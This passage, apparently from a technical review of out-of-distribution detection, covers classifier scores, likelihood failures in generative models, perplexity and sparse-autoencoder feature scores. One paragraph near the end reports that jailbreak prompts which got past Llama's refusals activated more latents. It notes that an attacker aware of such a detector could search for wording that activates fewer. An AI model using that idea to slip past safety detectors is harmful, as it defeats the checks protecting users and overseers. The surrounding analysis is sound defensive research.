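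They trained ResNet-18 networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied *r*, the share of waterbirds photographed on water and of landbirds photographed on land. If the two classes are equally common, the lift of "waterbird" and "water" is 2*r*, so it rises from 1 at *r* = 0.5 to 1.8 at *r* = 0.9. The spurious OOD images were photographs of land and water without birds. With the energy score, the FPR95 was:

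| OOD images | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water without birds | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

The detector accepted more images of every kind when class and background went together more often. The spurious images were always the hardest to detect, even at *r* = 0.5, when the background carried no information about the class. Each figure averages four training runs that typically differed by 10 to 15 points, so the rise from 59.9% to 74.2% is only suggestive. The classifier's answers are clearer evidence, since on average the networks classified 93.9% of the birdless water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the birdless land scenes as landbirds.

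In a second test, Ming and colleagues trained networks to tell grey hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities, where 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men. The spurious OOD images were photographs of bald men. The detector's FPR95 was 71.3% on these images, compared with 5.6% to 18.9% on the three unrelated collections, and the networks classified 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired.

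The researchers also prove that a background can produce any level of confidence. In their model, the classes are equally likely in the simplest case, and the invariant and environmental features both follow Gaussian distributions whose means depend on the class. A classifier can lower its error by using a weighted combination *t* of the environmental features alongside the invariant ones. If an image has no invariant features of either class, only *t* is left, and the probability of the first class is

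*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β*t*))

where β measures how informative the background was in training. With 2β = 1, a background with *t* = 4 gives a probability of 98%. A threshold on confidence can't catch such an image.

A distance score could still detect spurious inputs if the embedding shows that the invariant features are missing. In the bird experiment at *r* = 0.7, using the Mahalanobis distance instead of the maximum softmax probability reduced the average FPR95 from 47.5% to 0.8% for non-spurious images, but only from 74.7% to 69.4% for spurious ones. In the hair experiment, the embeddings of bald men lay between those of the two classes and partly overlapped them.

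Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, remove the background before scoring. A segmentation network labels each pixel as background or as part of a known class, and the score is the network's average confidence over the pixels it assigns to known classes. This method detected 99% of the birdless scenes, compared with 23% to 42% for five existing scores, and 74% of the bald men, compared with at most 29%.

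Part of the improvement comes from the extra network, which has learned to locate birds in an image. The bird test is also fairly easy, since it mostly requires deciding whether a scene contains a bird. An unfamiliar animal that the segmentation network labels as a bird would be harder to recognise. Still, the result shows that detection depends heavily on the choice of features. Kaur and colleagues judge whether an input is OOD by its relevant part alone, so a bird on snow remains in-distribution even if all the training photographs show birds on trees.

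### Whether the usual remedies help

Li and colleagues tested the main ways to improve a classifier's scores. One of these, adding a distance score to a logit score, helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. When a new class has the same embeddings as a known class, it also has the same logits, so combining the two scores doesn't help tell the classes apart.

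**Outlier exposure** trains the classifier to be unsure about examples from outside its classes. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one in the usual way and one with added outliers from another collection of photographs. The outliers improved detection on most tests with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. They also made the network less accurate on its own classes, by over 10% when the appearance of those classes had changed. A network that has learned to be unsure about a wide range of images may also become unsure about unusual images of its own classes, such as a dog in a raincoat.

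**Ensembles** use disagreement between networks as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as the training set grows. To illustrate this, they kept the embedding of an ImageNet network fixed and trained a last layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, approximating the uncertainty about its weights. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single network.

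The argument has a gap, because training data determine only the weights that affect predictions on the training inputs. If a feature for wings is inactive in every photograph of a cat or dog, adding more such photographs won't determine its weight. Networks could therefore keep giving it different weights unless training shrinks unused weights to zero. The experiment also varied only the last layer, whereas separately trained networks can learn different features. Dietterich and Guyer expect ensembles to bring large gains only if their members learn different representations.

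**An "unknown" class** gives the classifier a correct answer for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers. The added class therefore worked for inputs similar to its training examples and for little else. More varied examples might help it recognise more inputs, but we can't tell how much from an experiment with only two kinds of "unknown" example.

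Larger pretrained networks learn more features, so they are more likely to represent something new. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks of different sizes. Performance improved with scale, but slowly on ImageNet-OOD. For the largest network, a vision transformer pretrained on a huge collection of web images, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 points below 100%. The best of six practical scores was well below the oracle, and choosing the best directions for each OOD collection closed much of that gap.

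They also compared 54 networks and found that more accurate classifiers were generally better at detection. Above about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the choice of pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best detectors of ImageNet-OOD had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. These images belong to none of the classifier's 1,000 classes, but they weren't unusual compared with all the data those networks had been trained on.

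### What classifier scores are still good for

A detector's usefulness depends on both its score and the inputs it receives. Even far-OOD images can be hard to detect. On Textures, which Li and colleagues count as far-OOD, the maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 48% to 71%, depending on the network. Other scores do much better on some far-OOD images. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are OOD. At an FPR95 of 66.5%, the detector flags about 34 of them along with 45 of the 900 familiar inputs, so more than half of its alarms are false. At 0.8%, the figure for the Mahalanobis distance on non-spurious images in the bird experiment, it flags 99 of the 100 with the same 45 false alarms. A developer who expects only far-OOD inputs may reasonably use such a score after testing it on similar inputs.

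Earlier layers can also contain information that the last embedding lacks, which is why Lee and colleagues combined several layers. The oracle experiments used only the last embedding, so they don't rule out that adding earlier layers would improve detection on harder images.

Logit scores are also still useful for preventing mistakes, since a classifier that must choose one label for an image of both a cat and a dog may well choose the wrong one.

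Classifier scores also have no ready replacement. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this requires knowing how probable the input is under that other distribution, which nobody knows in advance. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues implies that any guarantee needs an assumption about that distribution. Anyone who uses classifier scores implicitly assumes that OOD inputs lack the features that separate the known classes. This assumption usually holds for house numbers but failed for the dogs in the first experiment.

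### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when any algorithm could learn the task from in-distribution data alone. The paper extends work that they first published in 2022. Let π be the share of OOD inputs among those that arrive after training. The risk of a classifier *h* is its average loss on the mixture, counting both wrong labels and wrong decisions about what is OOD:

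*R*(*h*) = (1 − π) *R*_in(*h*) + π *R*_out(*h*)

An algorithm receives a training set *S* of *n* familiar examples and returns a classifier *A*(*S*). Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

E[*R*(*A*(*S*))] − inf *R*(*h*) ≤ ε(*n*), with ε(*n*) → 0 as *n* grows

for every pair of distributions in an allowed set and every π below 1. The infimum (inf) is the lowest risk that any classifier of the chosen type can approach. The algorithm doesn't have to be perfect, but with enough data it must come close to the best available classifier. A second version of the definition uses AUROC instead of risk.

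Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection isn't learnable in general if the familiar and OOD distributions can overlap. For example, suppose one image makes up a quarter of the familiar inputs. If no OOD inputs arrive, the best classifier accepts this image. But if 90% of inputs are OOD and all of those are this same image, about 97% of its appearances are OOD, and the best classifier flags it. The training data look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which classifier to return.

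Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, a large enough training set eventually contains nearly every input that the familiar distribution produces, so an algorithm can memorise those inputs and flag all others.

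The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but far too large for memorising them to be practical. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10^7398 different images. A description by ten binary features allows only 1,024 combinations, so a modest data set could cover all the common ones. Memorising these combinations is feasible, but it detects only the differences that the ten features record.

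The results for restricted sets of distributions are more encouraging. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both class and style (far-OOD images). They also find theoretical support for some existing scores, including the maximum softmax probability and the energy score. They recommend designing different algorithms for different situations instead of expecting one to work everywhere. These results are compatible with the 53.7% for dogs, because a proof that some algorithm can learn to detect dogs doesn't imply that training a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks will do it.

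*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* argues that these results are too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. Fang and colleagues' definition is uniform, meaning that the same ε(*n*) must hold for every allowed pair of distributions. The newer paper also considers non-uniform learnability, in which the amount of data needed may depend on the distributions, and proves that detection is non-uniformly learnable in several cases where it isn't uniformly learnable. But a developer who doesn't know the OOD distribution can't use such a result to work out how many training examples are enough.

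## Scoring inputs by their estimated probability

A density model learns from the reference data, without labels, to estimate how probable an input is. Because it has no classes to separate, in principle it has to account for everything in a photograph, including wings, which a classifier of cats and dogs can ignore. The detector flags inputs with a low likelihood, meaning the probability or density that the model gives them. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces this proposal to Bishop in 1994.

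An input's probability density depends on the coordinates used to represent it, so scoring inputs by density can fail even when the model estimates density perfectly. In practice, the method has failed on some of the easiest test images.

### How density models compute a likelihood

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, generates an image one pixel at a time. It predicts how probable each value of the next pixel is, given the pixels before it, and the likelihood of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

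*p*(*x*) = Πᵢ *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

A normalising flow, such as Glow or RealNVP, uses an invertible function *f* to turn images into what should look like Gaussian noise. Its log-likelihood has two terms:

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_noise(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

The first term measures how probable the resulting noise is, and the second how much *f* stretches or shrinks the space around *x*. For example, suppose *x* is a single number and *f*(*x*) = (*x* − 5)/2. Then *f* maps *x* = 7 to 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. Because *f* halves all distances, the density at *x* = 7 is half of that, 0.121.

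A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to its training images. Its weighted denoising error, averaged over many noise levels, gives a bound on an image's likelihood, so a detector can score the image by this error (the diffusion loss) instead of its likelihood. A variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a code and rebuilds it, also gives only a bound.

Researchers usually report −log₂ *p*(*x*) divided by the number of values in the image, in bits per dimension. A lower figure means a more probable image.

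### House numbers that score as more probable than the training images

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, the small pictures of animals and vehicles, and separately on FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. The averages were:

| Training images | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
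| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of a single colour | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap in log-likelihood between the house numbers and the CIFAR-10 test images comes to about 3,300 bits per image. PixelCNN and a VAE also scored house numbers higher. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, and house numbers scored higher throughout training. The effect didn't occur when the datasets were swapped, as a Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers.

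In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of only 8.3% on house numbers for both Glow and a newer PixelCNN. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would catch the house numbers but miss images of random noise, which the usual rule separated perfectly from CIFAR-10.

### Why simple images score so high

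Serrà and colleagues attribute the effect to image complexity. They took images of random noise and averaged the pixels in larger and larger blocks, until each image had a single colour. The likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the images became simpler. They also compressed images from many collections with standard lossless methods such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9. Compressed size would therefore detect OOD images about as accurately as the density model does.

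Nalisnick and colleagues give a related explanation based on variance. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ² gives data with mean 0 and variance *v* an average log density of −*v*/(2σ²) plus a constant, so data that vary less score higher. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less. Summed over all pixel positions, their variance is 50 to 54 in the three colour channels, compared with 59 to 68 for CIFAR-10. As this explanation predicts, moving an image's colours towards mid-grey raised its likelihood. The full argument uses a quadratic approximation of the log-likelihood, which the researchers call crude, and applies only to flows whose stretching term is the same for every image.

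Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the flows to find how this happens. A flow consists of many coupling layers. Each one splits its input into two parts, *a* and *b*, and uses *a* to change *b*:

*b*′ = (*b* + *t*(*a*)) · exp(*s*(*a*))

The layer adds the sum of the numbers in *s*(*a*) to the log-likelihood, so large values of *s* raise the likelihood. But they also magnify *b*′, and large values of *b*′ are improbable as Gaussian noise. The flow can avoid this only if −*t*(*a*) predicts *b* closely, which leaves little to magnify. When the pixels in *a* and *b* alternate like the squares of a chessboard, *b* is easy to predict, because a pixel surrounded by black pixels is usually black. A flow trained only on clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits just as easily.

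Kirichenko and colleagues then restricted the networks that compute *s* and *t* so that they could no longer copy neighbouring pixels. The flow trained on clothing now gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits. A flow trained on photographs of faces also improved, but still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. Copying neighbours therefore explains much of the effect in flows. Something similar may happen in PixelCNN, which has no coupling layers but also predicts each pixel from earlier ones, many of them nearby.

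### The most probable image is almost never sampled

The CIFAR-10 model gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images, yet it doesn't generate house numbers. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains this by the difference between density and probability in high dimensions.

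A Gaussian with 3,072 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has its highest density at the origin, about 2²²¹⁶ times the density at a typical sample. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1, so nearly all samples lie close to √3072, or 55.4, from the origin. The chance that a sample lands within half that distance is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, despite the higher density there, because halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2³⁰⁷². If the origin represents a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but nearly every sample looks like noise.

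The typical set contains the inputs whose surprise is close to the average surprise, or entropy, *H*:

|−log *p*(*x*) − *H*| ≤ ε

An input can fall outside this set by being too probable as well as too improbable. The 2019 paper turns the definition into a test for batches of *M* inputs:

1. Average −log *p*(*x*) over the training images to estimate *H*.
2. Average −log *p*(*x*) over the new batch and take the absolute difference from *H*.
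3. Repeat step 2 for many random batches of held-out familiar images, and set ε so that 99% of them pass.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches, while flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With PixelCNN trained on clothing, it flagged just 1% of batches of 25 printed letters, because the letters and the clothing had nearly the same distribution of likelihoods. Any score computed from the likelihood alone will separate the two poorly. The test also assumes that all inputs in a batch come from the same source, which Kirichenko and colleagues consider unrealistic for most applications.

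*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes another measure of typicality, which works on single inputs and uses the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the input. In the Gaussian example, the length of this gradient equals the input's distance from the origin, so it is zero at the origin and about 55 for typical samples. The paper reports strong results for this measure on various benchmarks but notes that the typical-set explanation has critics.

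Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on what one measures. The average of a Gaussian sample's coordinates is close to 0, so the origin looks typical by that measure. The entropy-based definition avoids choosing what to measure, but it uses the density, which depends on the coordinate system. Typicality therefore still requires choosing features.

### A very small error is enough

The typical-set explanation could hold even for a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that a distribution of animal and vehicle images never produces a house number. If so, house numbers have zero density under the true distribution, and the high likelihood the model assigns them is an estimation error.

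The error can involve very little probability. Suppose a model generates images like those in CIFAR-10 almost all the time, and a house number once in 2¹⁰⁰ samples. A Glow trained on house numbers encodes them at 2.057 bits per dimension, or about 6,300 bits per image. Making them this rare adds 100 bits, for a total of about 6,400. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needs about 10,600 bits for an average CIFAR-10 test image. House numbers would therefore score thousands of bits better than familiar images, even though nobody would ever see the model generate one and the effect on the training loss would be negligible.

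Kirichenko and colleagues prove a general version of this point. For any bounded density and any finite training set, another density gives the training images the same likelihood and gives any chosen finite set of OOD images an arbitrarily high likelihood. Both densities score equally on the training objective, so the design of the network determines which one it learns. Flows can represent the difference between two collections of images, since the researchers successfully trained them to give one collection a high likelihood and the other a low one.

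*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) examines whether typical sets or inaccurate models cause the failures. Some energy-based models do give the problematic images a lower likelihood than familiar ones, so the failure isn't inevitable. But the paper's experiments indicate that these models' densities can still be inaccurate at OOD inputs, so a model may rank images correctly without estimating their density well.

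The explanations are largely compatible. Which images score too high depends on their complexity, and the structure of the coupling layers explains how flows favour those images. The arithmetic for house numbers explains why neither training nor inspecting samples reveals the problem.

### Likelihood ratios need a guess about the OOD inputs

Li and colleagues argue that the likelihood answers the wrong question. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are proportional to a ratio of two densities:

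*p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x* | in-distribution)

If an image has high density under both distributions because it is simple, that effect cancels in their ratio, as does the effect of any change of coordinates. But someone has to choose the density in the numerator, and the reference data provide no information about it.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) used a background model for this purpose. According to Serrà and colleagues, they trained it on randomly altered versions of the reference images, on the theory that the alterations destroy the objects but leave statistics such as the amount of black background. The ratio should then depend mainly on the objects. Serrà and colleagues need no second model. They treat a lossless compressor as a model of images in general, and subtract the compressed size *L*(*x*) from the surprise:

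*S*(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*x*) − *L*(*x*)

Suppose a CIFAR-10 image takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the density model and 5 after compression, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3. Subtracting the second number from the first gives scores of −1.5 for the CIFAR-10 image and −0.6 for the house number. The house number has the higher score, so it now looks less familiar.

Cai and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, compared the two corrections with plain likelihood. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution, the AUROCs were:

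| Model | OOD images | Likelihood | Background ratio | Compressor correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | House numbers | 7.0% | 16.1% | 88.3% |
| Glow | Handwritten digits | 0.1% | 0.3% | 85.8% |
| Glow | LSUN (scenes) | 89.0% | 73.0% | 21.3% |
| PixelCNN++ | House numbers | 12.9% | 94.9% | 73.7% |
| PixelCNN++ | Handwritten digits | 0.0% | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| PixelCNN++ | LSUN (scenes) | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.0% |

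Both corrections lowered the AUROC on LSUN, which plain likelihood had already detected well. Using a compressor is reasonable if the OOD images are simpler than the training data, but a developer who doesn't know what inputs will arrive can't assume that. For near-OOD images, the benefit depends on the model. When Serrà and colleagues tested CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 58.2% to 73.6% with Glow, but only from 52.6% to 53.5% with PixelCNN++.

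Cai and Li instead change the training by giving the model an extra channel that shows the outlines of objects. (The "frequency" in their title means fine detail in an image, not how often a feature occurs.) Together with the compressor correction, this raised Glow's AUROC on house numbers to 91.5% but lowered it on LSUN to 11.4%.

Diffusion models have the same bias. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that complexity strongly affects the models' likelihood bound, mainly through the terms for low noise levels, and proposes a ratio that corrects for this effect.

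### A better density model can be a worse detector

It would be natural to expect that better density models will eventually solve the problem. Li and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Familiar inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and OOD inputs come from N(2, 1). The density model is N(μ, 1), and the detector flags inputs with low density under it. The results for several values of μ are:

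| μ | Extra surprise of familiar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 85.5% |
| −1 | 0.72 bits | 91.9% |
| −3 | 6.49 bits | 92.1% |
| 1 | 0.72 bits | 50.0% |

The perfect model, with μ = 0, gives −2 and 2 the same probability density, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Moving μ to the left makes the model worse but the detector better, because larger numbers then get a lower density over nearly the whole range. The likelihood ratio also ranks larger numbers as more likely to be OOD, and no detector can beat its AUROC of 92.1%. Moving μ to the right by 1 harms the model exactly as much as moving it to the left by 1, but makes the detector no better than guessing, so choosing the helpful direction requires knowing where the OOD inputs lie.

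Li and colleagues found similar conflicts in real models. They fitted the density model behind the Mahalanobis score, a mixture of Gaussians with one for each class, to the ImageNet embeddings of a ResNet-50. They then gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which doesn't reflect how the embeddings vary. The model fitted the embeddings less and less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. They also compared RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on photographs of faces. Detection of CIFAR-10 images at first improved as likelihood improved, but the flows with the best likelihoods detected them less well.

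Their most recent model was a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, and they used its diffusion loss as the score. The score detected iNaturalist's wild species reasonably well but failed badly on Textures, a collection of patterned surfaces. When the researchers added noise to the texture images, the model often reconstructed the originals accurately, although it had never trained on Textures. Repeating patterns may be easy to restore from their surroundings, much as a flow can predict a pixel from its neighbours.

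One response is to estimate the density of an image's embedding instead of its pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on embeddings from an ImageNet classifier. The flows trained on faces or house numbers detected images from the other datasets with AUROCs close to 100%. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 73%, but it did give them a lower average likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The embeddings still had 1,792 dimensions, so the improvement came mostly from what they represent, not from their smaller size.

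Li and colleagues agree that the representation should keep only the differences that matter. They imagine a training set that is half dogs, divided equally among 1,000 breeds, and half cats, divided equally among 10. Each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the set and each cat breed 5%, so a model that learns the breeds perfectly assigns an ordinary dog a surprise 6.6 bits higher than an ordinary cat. If the aim is to detect other animals, the model should estimate the frequencies of "dog" and "cat" and ignore the breeds.

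### Perplexity in text

For text, the usual likelihood score is perplexity. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text with *n* tokens is

perplexity = 2^(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁))

The exponent in the formula for perplexity is the average surprise per token. A perplexity of 8 means the tokens were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely ones.

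Suppose the airline's booking assistant receives three requests of ten tokens each. Predictable tokens have a surprise of 2 bits and rare ones 10 bits:

| Request | Rare tokens | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary booking | 0 | 2.0 bits | 4 |
| A fluent request to book a seat for an octopus | 1 | 2.8 bits | 7 |
| An ordinary booking under a rare surname | 4 | 5.2 bits | 37 |

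The surname scores as much stranger than the octopus because the model splits it into several tokens that are hard to predict. A longer text about the octopus would look even more ordinary, because "tank" and "tentacles" are easier to predict once "octopus" has appeared, and because a single rare token in a text of 100 raises the perplexity only from 4 to 4.2. Perplexity therefore responds more to unfamiliar wording than to an unfamiliar subject. Consistent with this, Arora and colleagues found that average token probability separated film reviews from business reviews much better than familiar news topics from new ones.

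A likelihood ratio could remove the effect of the surname. If the surname has a surprisal of 40 bits under both the model fine-tuned on bookings and a general language model, the difference is zero. If "octopus" has a surprisal of 10 bits under the fine-tuned model and 6 under the general one, the 4-bit difference is evidence that the request is unusual for an airline. This method again relies on a guess, that OOD requests resemble general web text. A message in another company's private codes would be improbable under both models, so the ratio might miss it, even though perplexity alone would flag it.

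## Scoring inputs by the features they activate

Four detectors from 2026 start from an explicit list of features, whereas perplexity and classifier scores summarise an input without showing which features it has. Using such a list brings the detectors close to the definition by feature counts. Three of them use the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the fourth, OCO, uses the labels that a network gives to different parts of an image.

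### Adding up rare latents

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, score a text by how hard it is to describe with an SAE. Let *h* be a language model's activations for one token, *ĥ* the SAE's reconstruction of them and *z*ᵢ the strength of latent *i*. Their score is

*F* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / *s* + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ ln((1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ)

Here *s* is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and *p*ᵢ is the share of training examples in which latent *i* is active. A higher score means a less familiar input. A text's score is the average over its tokens, so one strange phrase in a long prompt has little effect on the score. Suresh and colleagues call *F* an energy score, but it is unrelated to the energy that Liu and colleagues compute from logits.

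A latent adds these amounts to the sum:

| Frequency of the latent | Added at strength 1 | Added at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 34.5 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −1.4 | −6.9 |

If every active latent had a strength of 1, the sum would equal the surprise under independence, apart from a constant and the use of natural logarithms instead of bits. Because the sum weights each latent's rarity by its strength, a latent with a frequency of 20% and a strength of 5 counts as much as one with a strength of 1 that is 200 times rarer.

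Like any score that assumes independence, the sum can't detect a new pairing of common features, such as a cow on a beach. The reconstruction error might detect it if the pairing changes the activations in a way the SAE can't reconstruct, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

Correlated latents cause the opposite error, because the sum counts each one separately. Ten latents that always activate together, each with a frequency of 0.1% and a strength of 1, add 69 to the score instead of 6.9.

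### Tests on misspelt text

It is hard to find text that is certainly unfamiliar to a large language model, so Suresh and colleagues first trained a small model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain almost no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was divided into tokens. The researchers then misspelt a chosen share of the words by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key or changing capitalisation.

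The number of different latents active over a text rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words, and was nearly 30% higher than for the clean text when every word had a typo. This measurement requires an SAE with an activity penalty, because a TopK SAE makes the same number of latents available for each token.

The energy score rose too. Its average was 527.9 for the training stories, 558.0 for modern poetry, 568.7 for stories with half the words misspelt and 600.4 for Shakespeare. At telling misspelt stories from clean ones, the AUROCs were:

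| Score | 20% of words misspelt | 80% of words misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.2% | 98.2% |
| Entropy | 57.3% | 78.4% |

The energy score did best at both levels, though its lead over the Mahalanobis distance was small for heavily misspelt text. Typos and literary style are changes in wording, so these tests don't show whether the score would detect a fluent request with unusual content, such as booking a seat for an octopus.

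Because different training runs find different latents, Suresh and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other random starting points for the SAE and got nearly identical results. A sum over all latents can be stable even when individual latents are not, as Gerasimov and colleagues' finding about shared subspaces suggested.

The score also helped to choose training data. When the researchers fine-tuned the small model on misspelt stories, it learned more from those with high energy than from those with low energy. It reached a given level of performance in two-thirds as many steps with the top-scoring tenth as with the bottom tenth. The benefit was minimal for Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger open model, probably because its training data already included many typos.

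The small model's SAE was trained on the same stories as the model, but Llama's SAE was trained on people's conversations with chatbots. Its reconstruction error therefore depends on how unusual a text is for such conversations, so a passage of legal prose might be hard to reconstruct even if Llama's pretraining data included thousands like it.

### Whether extra latents explain the mistakes

Suresh and colleagues also put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 82.1% to 74.9%. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though its reasoning usually mentioned the typo. In Llama, where the researchers could inspect the activations, the number of active latents rose as accuracy fell.

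A fall of almost 16 points from so few typos is surprising. Llama may have memorised some of the original MMLU questions, and a typo may have been enough to disrupt the match with the memorised text, which may explain part of the fall. On MMLU-CF, a version of the exam designed to avoid questions found in models' training data, Llama fell only about half as far, from 53.7% to 46.3%, with fifteen times as many typos (in 75% of the words).

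It is also unclear whether the additional latents cause mistakes. A typo is a real property of a text, so a latent that responds to it may be accurate, although Suresh and colleagues describe the additional latents as spurious. One of their experiments provides an indirect test. They fine-tuned Llama to bring its latents on speech-recognition transcripts containing errors closer to its latents on the clean versions. The share of questions about the transcripts that Llama answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but on clean passages it rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%. If the fine-tuning had worked only by removing latents activated by transcription errors, accuracy on clean passages should have risen little.

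Jailbreak prompts gave a similar but weaker result. Prompts that got past Llama's refusals tended to activate more latents than prompts that failed. A detector based on this difference classified about two-thirds of the prompts correctly, when guessing would get half. Both groups were adversarial prompts, so the comparison didn't test whether the detector can distinguish attacks from ordinary prompts. It also used a fixed set of prompts, whereas an attacker who knew about the detector could look for wording that activates fewer latents.

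### Comparing latents with class averages

In a classifier, an image can be unusual for its class even if all its latents are common. A latent for wheels may be active in a tenth of all training images but in almost no images of dogs. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore compare an image's latents with those of the class that the classifier predicts. Their method, SAID, works as follows:

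1. Train a TopK SAE on the activations of each of several layers, using the classifier's own training images.
2. For each class and layer, average the latents over the training images of that class.
3. For a new image, take the predicted class and compute the cosine similarity between the image's latents and the class average, separately for each layer.
4. Average the similarities over the layers. A higher result means a more familiar image.

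A latent's class average is a kind of feature count, because it equals the share of the class's images in which the latent is active, multiplied by its average strength in those images. If "fur" is active in 80% of dog photographs with an average strength of 5, its class average is 4.

Suppose the averages for "dog" are 4 for fur, 3 for pointed ears and 0 for a plain blue background. A photograph with the values (8, 6, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1, because only the proportions matter. An aeroplane that the classifier mistakes for a dog might have the values (1, 0, 4) and a similarity of 0.19. The SAE learned only from familiar images, so it may have no latent for wings, but the aeroplane still scores low because it mainly activates the latent for a blue background, which is not typical of dogs.

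Averaging discards which latents occur together. Suppose half of the dog photographs in the training data activate a latent for snow, the other half activate one for a sofa, and none activate both. If each latent has a strength of 1 when active, the class average is (0.5, 0.5). A photograph of a dog in the snow, with values (1, 0), has a similarity of 0.71 to this average. A photograph of a dog on a sofa in the snow, with values (1, 1), has a similarity of 1, so the combination that never occurred in training gets the highest possible score.

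Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID with two networks trained on ImageNet, a vision transformer (ViT) and a ResNet-50. With the ViT, SAID's average AUROC over eight OOD collections was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven existing scores. With the ResNet-50, the average was 89.6%, compared with 89.3% for ViM.

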